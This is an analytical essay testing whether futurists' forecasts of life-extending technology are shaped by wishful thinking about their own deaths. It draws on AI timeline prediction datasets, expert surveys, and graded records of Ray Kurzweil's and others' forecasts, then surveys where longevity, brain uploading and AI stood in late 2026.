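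Kelly and a researcher collected all the singularity predictions they could find and charted them against the predictors' birth dates. In half the cases, the singularity would come before the predictor died if every predictor lived to 100, which is a generous assumption. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so he counts as living to see his singularity. If he died at 80, he would miss it by 17 years. Kelly also reduced each person's view to a single year. His chart lists Bostrom under 2004, although Bostrom had spread his estimate over the whole century and beyond.

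Kelly worded the law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within" the predictor's lifetime. This is weaker than the pattern Maes reported, because a 25-year-old who expects a singularity in ten years fits Kelly's wording but isn't predicting that it will arrive just in time. Kelly's chart falls short of even the weaker version, since only half of its predictions fit, and he says he hadn't looked at many others. He also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve a wish, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can imagine before it. If that is right, people should predict technologies they dread within their lifetimes just as often as ones they want.

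### Counting the predictions

The best-known tests all use the MIRI dataset. Researchers for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong (2012) turned each of the 95 into a single year, using the midpoint of any range. His colleague Kaj Sotala then compared the years with the predictors' ages and posted the results in the comments. Sotala assumed that everyone would die at 80, or at their current age if they were already older.

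Armstrong and Sotala reported a further count in their 2012 conference paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. AI Impacts later removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys and other doubtful entries, which cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation between age and expected waiting time for the smaller collection.

| Test | Predictions | Result |
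|---|---|---|
| Sotala: does AI arrive before the predictor's expected death? | 65 | Yes in 31, no in 34 |
| The same, with only each person's first prediction | 46 | Yes in 19, no in 27 |
| Sotala: is the date within five years of expected death? | 37 | Yes in 6 (16%) |
| Armstrong and Sotala: the same question | 55 | Yes in 12 (22%) |
| AI Impacts: correlation between age and years until AI | At most 65 | −0.017 |

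The first two rows test Kelly's version of the law, and in both, fewer than half of the predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime. But the share depends heavily on the predictors' ages. If everyone expected AI in 2050, the 25-year-olds would all expect to live to see it and the 70-year-olds would not, even if nobody had thought about their own death.

Sotala published the 37 gaps used for the third row, but he had said that 46 people remained after he removed repeat predictions. He doesn't explain the difference. The missing nine may be people whose ages he didn't know but who would certainly be dead by the dates they predicted. He could count them as "no" without calculating a gap. This nearly fits, because removing nine from the 27 "no" cases leaves 18, and his list has 19 dates after expected death.

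The last row is the simplest test. If everybody expected AI in the year they turned 80, each extra year of age would mean one year less to wait, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation is practically zero. But with 65 predictions or fewer, chance can easily move a correlation by about 0.25 in either direction, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

These are different analyses of largely the same predictions, so they don't count as separate confirmations. The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues is independent of them and much larger, with 1,714 usable answers about when machines will outperform people at every task. The number of years respondents had worked in their field made no significant difference to their dates. Years in a field are only a rough stand-in for age, but a strong law should still have produced a detectable difference.

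### What chance would give

A figure of 16% or 22% looks low for a law, but some dates will fall near the predictor's death by accident, and Armstrong and Sotala don't say how many to expect. A rough baseline is easy to work out. Suppose that the dates are spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after it. That covers 61 years, and 11 of them are within five years of the death, so chance would put

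11 / 61 ≈ 18%

of the dates in the band. Out of 55 predictions, that is about 10. Armstrong and Sotala found 12, and chance alone would produce 12 or more around three times in ten.

If the dates are more spread out, fewer of them would fall in the band by chance. With a range of sixty years on either side, the expected share is 11/121, or 9%, which is 5 of the 55 predictions. Twelve would then be a clear excess. Armstrong and Sotala limited their graph to dates within thirty years of expected death, but they don't say how many of the 55 lay outside that range.

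Sotala's list is more helpful because it gives every value, from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after it. Of the 37 dates, 25 fall within thirty years of expected death. If those 25 were spread evenly, 4.5 would fall in the five-year band, and 6 do. This is no evidence of a law, although the sample is too small to reveal a modest effect.

If people were timing their forecasts to save themselves, the dates should cluster just before expected death and drop sharply afterwards. A band on both sides of death doesn't quite test this, because it also counts people who expect AI to arrive after they die. Sotala's list has 7 dates in the ten years before expected death, 2 in the year itself and 5 in the ten years after. Counting the year itself as just in time gives 9 against 5. A fair coin tossed 14 times will come up heads at least 9 times in about one attempt in five, so this is weak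 evidence too. The evidence is no stronger with Maes's own benchmark, the seventieth birthday, since 8 of the 37 dates (22%) fall within five years of it.

One reader of Armstrong's post suggested pairing the real ages and dates at random, then counting how many dates fall within a lifetime. This baseline requires no guess about the spread. If the shuffled pairs give the same count as the real ones, people's ages have no bearing on their forecasts. Someone replied that the real data looked roughly like that.

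### Human-level AI doesn't save anyone

A more serious limit, as AI Impacts points out, is that the tests are about human-level AI, which doesn't by itself stop anybody from dying. Maes looked at uploading, which would prevent death. The motive behind the law should therefore affect predicted dates for uploading or a singularity much more strongly than dates for human-level AI.

The collection also mixes people who long for advanced AI with people who dread it. If those who long for it predicted earlier dates as a result, and those who dread it predicted later ones, the two effects could cancel out. The tests are still relevant, because many people expect a singularity soon after human-level AI and so have a reason to want it early. But the results are strong evidence only against the claim that AI experts in general predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives.

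Later writers usually put the law that way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, describes it as a bias among AI experts about when AI will arrive, and cites Armstrong and Sotala for the lack of evidence. The original claim, that people who hope to be uploaded expect uploading just before they die, is still open. The only direct evidence for it is a plot that no longer exists, described from memory by one member of the audience, and the tests that might seem to refute it were of a different claim.

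A Swedish survey is a little more relevant, because one of its questions was about medicine. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. They asked whether AI would bring about various changes, and asked those who said yes how soon, with options from less than one year to more than twenty.

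Most respondents (82.6%) expected major medical breakthroughs. Of all the changes in the survey, these are the most likely to save an old person's life, so under the law older people should expect them sooner. The correlation between age and predicted date was −0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. Older people did give significantly earlier dates for two changes that would not save their lives, mass unemployment (−0.13) and superintelligence beyond human control (−0.19).

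Maes thought that mainly men hoped for immortality in silicon, because pregnancy gives women a more physical way to copy themselves. Fors Connolly and colleagues found no significant link between gender and any of the dates, though they didn't ask about uploading.

The survey has two weaknesses as a test of the law. First, a cancer drug that adds two years to a patient's life could count as a major breakthrough. Second, the last option was "more than 20 years", so a 30-year-old who expected a breakthrough in 25 years gave the same answer as one who expected it in 50 years, just in time to be saved by it.

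### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a rival theory, that people always predict human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away. Among experts, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 (39%) among non-experts. Of these 95 predictions, 15 had already failed, and those showed much the same pattern.

The usual explanation concerns the predictor's career rather than their survival. AI that is twenty years away is close enough for their work to matter now, but far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can call the prediction wrong.

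This rival theory could also account for what Maes saw. Someone who is fifty and thinks uploading is twenty years away will expect it at seventy, without having given a thought to dying. Only predictors of other ages can separate the two theories:

| Predictor's age | Years until uploading, if they date it to their seventieth birthday | Years until uploading, if it is always twenty years away |
|---|---|---|
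| 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 |

In the middle column the wait shrinks as people get older, and in the last column age makes no difference. The near-zero correlation that AI Impacts found fits the last column much better, at least for human-level AI.

The clustering may be partly an artefact. Twenty is a round number, and people with only a vague idea tend to choose round numbers. Armstrong also took midpoints, so he recorded "between ten and thirty years" as twenty. Interpreting the same kind of statement differently moves the median date in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* from 2030 to between 2033 and 2037. Under either interpretation, though, how far ahead people predicted looks fairly similar before and after 2000.

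Surveys of AI researchers fit the rival theory less well. If researchers always predicted AI the same number of years ahead, the expected date would move back a year every year. Grace and colleagues report the year by which researchers, taken together, gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task. In the 2016 survey it was 2061, 45 years ahead. In 2022 it was 2060, 38 years ahead, and in 2023 it was 2047, 24 years ahead. The last figure falls within the suspicious range, but researchers reached it by shortening their forecasts, mostly between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT came out. People who were protecting their careers, or timing AI to their own deaths, would have had no special reason to shorten their forecasts in 2023.

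### A better test

A better test would ask each person when they expect several events: one that could save them, such as a treatment that stops ageing; one they would welcome but that wouldn't save them, such as cheap fusion power; and one they dread. Respondents would give a range of years for each event, so researchers wouldn't have to choose a single year for them. They would also say how much they want a longer life and how long they expect to live without radical new medicine, because assuming that everyone dies at 80 is wrong for most people.

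If the law is true, older people should predict an earlier date for the treatment than younger people do, but not for fusion power. The effect should be strongest among those who most want to live longer, and weaker among people who have signed up for cryonics, because they hope the technology will still be useful to them after they die.

The test would need far more than 55 people. Suppose one person in ten always dates the treatment to within five years of their own death, and everyone else's dates spread evenly over thirty years on either side. Then 26% of the dates would fall within five years of death, instead of 18%. With 55 people, that is about 14 instead of 10, which could easily be luck. With 1,000 people, it is about 262 instead of 180, and chance would rarely produce more than 204.

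AI Impacts suggests a different test, which is whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also think it will come soon. If wishful thinking leads people to predict earlier dates, the two beliefs should go together. This test has the advantage of not depending on anyone's age.

In the Swedish survey, people who expected medical breakthroughs early also tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence early (a correlation of 0.42), and those who expected better living standards early tended to expect mass unemployment early (0.59). Someone whose dates came mainly from wishes would put the good things early and the bad things late. These respondents seem instead to have applied a general idea of how fast AI is moving to every question. However, part of the correlation may come from people who choose early dates whatever the question, and that habit could hide a smaller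 effect of wishful thinking.

Other results are mixed. The forecasters whom Epoch AI describes as expecting advanced AI fairly soon also saw a high risk of catastrophe. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave earlier dates than the rest. They also gave a higher median chance of an extremely good outcome (15%, against 10% for those from North America), as one would expect from wishful thinking. But their median chance of human extinction was higher too, at 10% against 5%.

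Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts a related question. Those who favoured building artificial general intelligence soon were more likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. This is unsurprising, since experts who see little danger have less reason to want a delay. Field asked when people should build the technology, not when they will, so the answers don't show whether experts who see little danger also expect it sooner.

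Data for the test AI Impacts proposes already exist. Of the 2,778 people who took part in the 2023 survey, 2,704 said how good or bad the outcome would be and 1,714 gave usable dates, so at least 1,640 did both. In a single round in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered questions about AI timelines and about AI's overall effect on the United States. Anyone with the individual answers could quickly calculate the correlation between the two.

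Interpreting it would be harder. Someone who expects an abrupt intelligence explosion may think that AI will come early and that nobody will have time to make it safe. That belief links "soon" with "bad" for reasons unrelated to wishes, and could hide a real effect of wishful thinking. Conversely, someone who thinks today's methods will lead straight to human-level AI may expect it soon and also expect it to be as manageable as today's systems.

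Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment. They could describe the same anti-ageing treatment to everyone and ask when it will exist, but tell half of the respondents, chosen at random, that it works only if a person starts it before the age of ten. The two descriptions should imply as similar a technical difficulty as possible, so that the main difference is whether the respondent could benefit. If both groups gave a median date of 2080, wishful thinking would have had no visible effect. If the median was 2070 among people who could benefit and 2080 among the others, wishful thinking would have made the predicted date about ten years earlier.

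## Which transhumanist forecasts have come true?

We can also look for wishful thinking in past forecasts, since the dates of many have now passed. If the wish to survive makes people too hopeful, their forecasts of longer life should fail more often than their forecasts about chess computers or telephones. Ray Kurzweil is the obvious person to test because he has published hundreds of dated forecasts on both kinds of subject since the 1980s.

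Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves along smooth exponential curves. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his estimate that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* used this reasoning to predict life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so readers can now check the first two sets of predictions.

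### From 86% to 7%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 forecasts for 2009. He counted 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (meaning he expected them to come true within a few years), 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, the score people usually quote.

Kurzweil graded his own forecasts generously. He counted his forecast that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery as correct, partly because people carried phones and music players in their shirt pockets. He had also forecast that databases would hold patients' lifetime records. In 2008 only 38% of American doctors in office practices used even a partial electronic system, but he pointed out that he had never said the practice would be common. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that loopholes like this make many of his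 forecasts almost impossible to prove wrong. Kurzweil fairly objects that some critics pick out a few failures and ignore the rest of his forecasts. One of them listed three hits and five misses.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, avoided both problems by asking volunteers to mark the forecasts in random order. Armstrong divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers gave 531 ratings on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Under the rules in the companion post on method, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, Kurzweil got two extra years and lost nothing for stating the obvious, but the volunteers were not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt.

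They rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for such specific claims, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging himself. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh came to a similar view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). The New Atlantis reported a harsher assessment by Alex Knapp of Forbes, who found most of the forecasts for 2009 wrong, including one that the economy would still be growing that year, when it was in deep recession.

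In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. About half of the ratings were "false", another 15% were "weakly false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". Forecasts were evidently much harder to get right twenty years ahead than ten.

Kurzweil's lowest score comes from the programmer Dan Luu. *Futurist predictions* checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts and found 7% of them accurate. Luu argues that a "weakly true" forecast is false when read as written. By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's record looks ordinary for his profession. His scores range from 7% to 86% mostly because people differ in how literally they read his words and which forecasts they include, so an overall score is weak evidence of whether a wish affected particular forecasts.

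### Computers in hospitals and longer lives

Kurzweil's own review lists 11 health forecasts for 2009. He marked nine of them (82%) fully correct and two partly correct, slightly better than his 78% fully correct overall. Neither Armstrong nor Luu gives a separate score for medicine.

Most of these health forecasts were about computers, though. They covered telemedicine, scans, digital records and surgeons who train in virtual reality, and none was about living longer. The main exception was a forecast that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease. Death rates had fallen, but Kurzweil gave much of the credit to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he called early bioengineering. He also wrote that a gene-modified cell treatment from United Therapeutics, whose board he sat on, "has cured pulmonary hypertension",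 although it was still in human trials. Other drugs now help patients with this disease live longer, but none cures it.

His bolder medical forecasts had later dates. According to Coast to Coast AM's *Human Life Expectancy*, Kurzweil predicted in the 1999 book that the human life span would exceed 100 years by 2019 and reach about 120 by 2029. In *Reinventing humanity*, he wrote that society would feel the full effects of a genetic revolution by 2020. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) checked the 1999 book's forecasts for that year one by one. The following table lists some of the medical forecasts alongside others he made by the same method.

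| Kurzweil's forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | Deep Blue did so in 1997 |
| People use translation software in ordinary conversation | 2019 | Came true shortly before the deadline |
| A $6,000 computer does 20 million billion calculations a second | 2019 | Too slow by a factor of about 1,000 |
| Convincing virtual touch for the whole body is widely available | 2019 | No |
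| Life expectancy passes 100 | 2019 | 78.9 in the United States |
| Medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy every year | About 2011 | No |
| Society feels the full effects of the genetic revolution | 2020 | No; regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in 2023 |

All three forecasts about longer or healthier lives failed, as the wishful-thinking theory predicts, but so did many that had nothing to do with survival. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the 2019 statements false, and these were mostly about virtual reality. If each medical forecast had the same 65% chance of failing as the average forecast for 2019, and they failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be 0.65³, or 27%. Because the three are closely related, the chance is higher than that. The sample is far too small to show that hope of survival made his forecasts worse.

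A reader of Armstrong's first assessment thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. That division fits the table better than one between computing and medicine.

### The date that keeps moving

Kurzweil's main promise about survival is "longevity escape velocity", the point when medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they live, so that it no longer falls as they age.

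Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that this would happen within ten years. In a 2013 interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*, he thought it would take another 15. By 2016, according to Luu, he was saying 2029, a date that Genetic Literacy Project also reports. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives 2030. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* gives roughly 2032, based on a lecture in October 2025, and Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) reports that he was still saying 2032 the following June.

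| Year of statement | Predicted year of escape velocity | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 2011 | 10 |
| 2013 | About 2028 | 15 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2024 | 2030 | 6 |
| 2025 | About 2032 | 7 |
| 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

Kurzweil's predicted date slipped by 18 years in the 15 years to 2016, which fits Luu's claim that it slips by more than a year every year. It has slipped by only three years in the ten since, so Kurzweil has recently been more consistent than his reputation suggests.

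His estimates of current progress are a bigger problem. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year. In a more recent talk, which the page *Ray Kurzweil* quotes, he says that people who look after their health gain up to four months a year. Business Today reports his latest figure as about five months. The estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but taken at face value they show no acceleration in 25 years. To get from five months to twelve by 2032, the rate would need to grow by about 16% every year.

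Official statistics show smaller gains than any of Kurzweil's figures. Luu notes that when Kurzweil put the yearly gain in life expectancy at "almost a half" of a year, the American figure was rising by about 0.2 years annually, and by only 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. American life expectancy has since risen from about 77 to 79, or roughly one month a year.

Kurzweil argued in his 2010 review that medicine had just become an information technology, so it would start to improve exponentially, as computers had. Genome sequencing did improve this way, with the cost of sequencing a human genome falling from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later. But Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Researchers can now read genes cheaply, but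 they still have to find out which changes would help a patient and whether a treatment is safe.

### Other people's deadlines

The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey wrote for the BBC in 2004 that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would now be 82, so nobody can confirm the forecast for more than nine centuries. He also thought that all his proposed repairs for the damage of ageing should work in mice within ten years, and perhaps in people ten years later. Both dates have passed without such treatments. De Grey usually made the mouse deadline conditional on generous funding, and he received much less than he asked for. In 2023 his foundation began testing combinations of four treatments on about 1,000 middle-aged mice. It hoped to add a year to their lives, but the first trial fell short.

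The Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 and planned its "Avatar" project in four stages. By 2020, people would control a robot body with their thoughts, and by 2025, surgeons would be able to move a dying person's brain into one. By 2035, an artificial brain would hold a person's mind, and by 2045, people would live in bodies made of something like a hologram. The first stage has partly come true. In 2012 a paralysed woman with a brain implant used a robot arm to drink coffee, and others have since done similar things, but nobody can control an entire artificial body well enough to live in it as their own. Nobody has tried to move a human brain into a robot body.

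The idea of nanotechnology that transhumanists cared about comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which imagined assemblers that build things atom by atom and tiny machines that repair cells from the inside. In a 1995 Wired poll, Drexler expected an assembler by 2015 and cell repair by 2018. Neither exists, but the first step he suggested in 1981, designing proteins, has gone well. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing it, and AI has since made it much easier.

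### Where the technologies stand in late 2026

In 1999 Kurzweil first forecast human-level AI by 2029, an idea many researchers then found absurd, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. He told Science Friday that he was keeping this date and 2045 for the singularity, though human-level AI would probably come sooner. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). After that, the 2029 forecast no longer looks far-fetched. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, with judges who question each candidate for two hours. In a 2025 experiment at the University of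 California, San Diego, people who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a human for five minutes picked the AI as the human 73% of the time.

Progress against ageing, by contrast, seems to have been slow. Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at the age of 122, and nobody since has reached 120. This record is a slow test, because a 60-year-old who began a perfect treatment today could not break it until 2089. Life expectancy is a quicker test because it rises as soon as death rates fall, and it hasn't risen much.

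Some researchers are testing treatments for ageing itself. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Life Biosciences to begin a human trial of partial reprogramming, which uses three genes to make old cells behave more like young ones. The trial tests it on damaged optic nerves, so even a complete success would not show that it extends life.

AI is already helping to discover drugs. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with generative AI. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to having a drug candidate. Human tests began in 2021, and the lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if all goes well. Testing in people would then have taken eight or nine years, around five times as long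 as the part that AI sped up.

The forecast for uploading is much further from being met. In *'Human' machines*, a 1999 article in The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil said that scanning a person's brain and recreating its processes in a computer would be possible by 2029 and routine by 2040. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. The following year another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, roughly one five-hundredth of the whole brain.

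Scientists also can't yet turn a map of a brain's wiring into a working mind. They mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986 and still can't reproduce all its behaviour from the map. Researchers have done better with the fly, using a simplified computer model of its brain to predict which neurons make it stick out its tongue for sugar. In 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on a Japanese supercomputer. They built the model from general data on mouse brains, so it doesn't contain the mind or memories of any particular mouse.

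Kurzweil expected nanobots in the brain by about 2030, and MIT News reports that he still expects them in the 2030s. These molecule-sized robots would enter through the capillaries and connect people's brains to the cloud. Existing implants need surgery and mostly help people with paralysis. In 2024 doctors at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man who could hardly speak because of motor neurone disease could talk through a computer, which decoded signals from 256 electrodes with about 97% accuracy. Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in about twenty people by January 2026. These treatments restore ordinary abilities but don't make anyone cleverer.

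Nobody has revived a person from cryonic storage. The most relevant success is a 2023 experiment at the University of Minnesota, in which researchers stored rat kidneys for up to 100 days at about −150 °C, warmed them evenly with the help of magnetic nanoparticles, and transplanted them into rats, where the kidneys worked. A human brain is hundreds of times larger, which makes it much harder to cool and warm without damage. The kidneys also came from healthy animals, whereas cryonics companies start with people who have died.

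### Why the machines came first

Wishful thinking could explain part of this pattern. Kurzweil started with a rate of medical progress at least twice the real one, an error that happened to favour his own survival. But Luu finds the same habit of rounding up in his forecasts about computer chips, where nobody's life was at stake, which suggests a general enthusiasm for acceleration more than a fear of death. Transhumanists also badly wanted advanced AI, many because they hoped it would save them, and their forecast of it has held up well. Gloomy forecasters did no better in Luu's informal check. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

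An older set of forecasts is more revealing because the forecasters had no special interest in immortality, and they too did much better on computers than in other fields. In 1967 the strategists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked a panel to grade them, and the panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. The four worst-rated forecasts, as listed by Open Philanthropy, were two about human hibernation, one about peaceful uses of nuclear explosives and one about cheap missile defence.

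A difference in testing speed would also produce the same result. A computer can check a mathematical proof in hours or days, and engineers can copy a better program at almost no cost. Drug researchers have to wait for people to respond to treatment. To distinguish this explanation from wishful thinking, one would need to compare Kurzweil's forecasts of longer life with his forecasts about equally biological subjects that don't affect his survival, such as crops or baldness. His health forecasts for 2009 don't allow that comparison because so many were about computers.

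Advocates also reply that they always expected the great medical advances to come after superintelligence. This is true of some of them. Amodei's compressed century of biology begins only once very powerful AI exists, so his main forecast can't be tested yet. But Kurzweil's earlier forecasts put major medical advances first. In 2001 he expected longevity escape velocity about 18 years before human-level AI. His essay from that year ends with a section called "Plan to Stick Around", which advises readers to look after themselves the old-fashioned way a little longer so that medicine can keep them alive until the singularity. He now expects escape velocity about three years after human-level AI.

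The new order makes more sense, because it gives a reason for medicine to speed up suddenly. Kurzweil also predicts that simulated "digital trials" will replace slow trials on humans. The FDA moved a little in this direction in 2025, when it announced plans to phase out animal testing for some drugs, partly in favour of computer models, but it still requires trials in people. Researchers would first have to show that simulated patients respond as real ones do, and for ageing that could take decades. Kurzweil's current dates leave three years between human-level AI and escape velocity, and rentosertib may need longer than that just to get from its first Phase 3 patient to approval.
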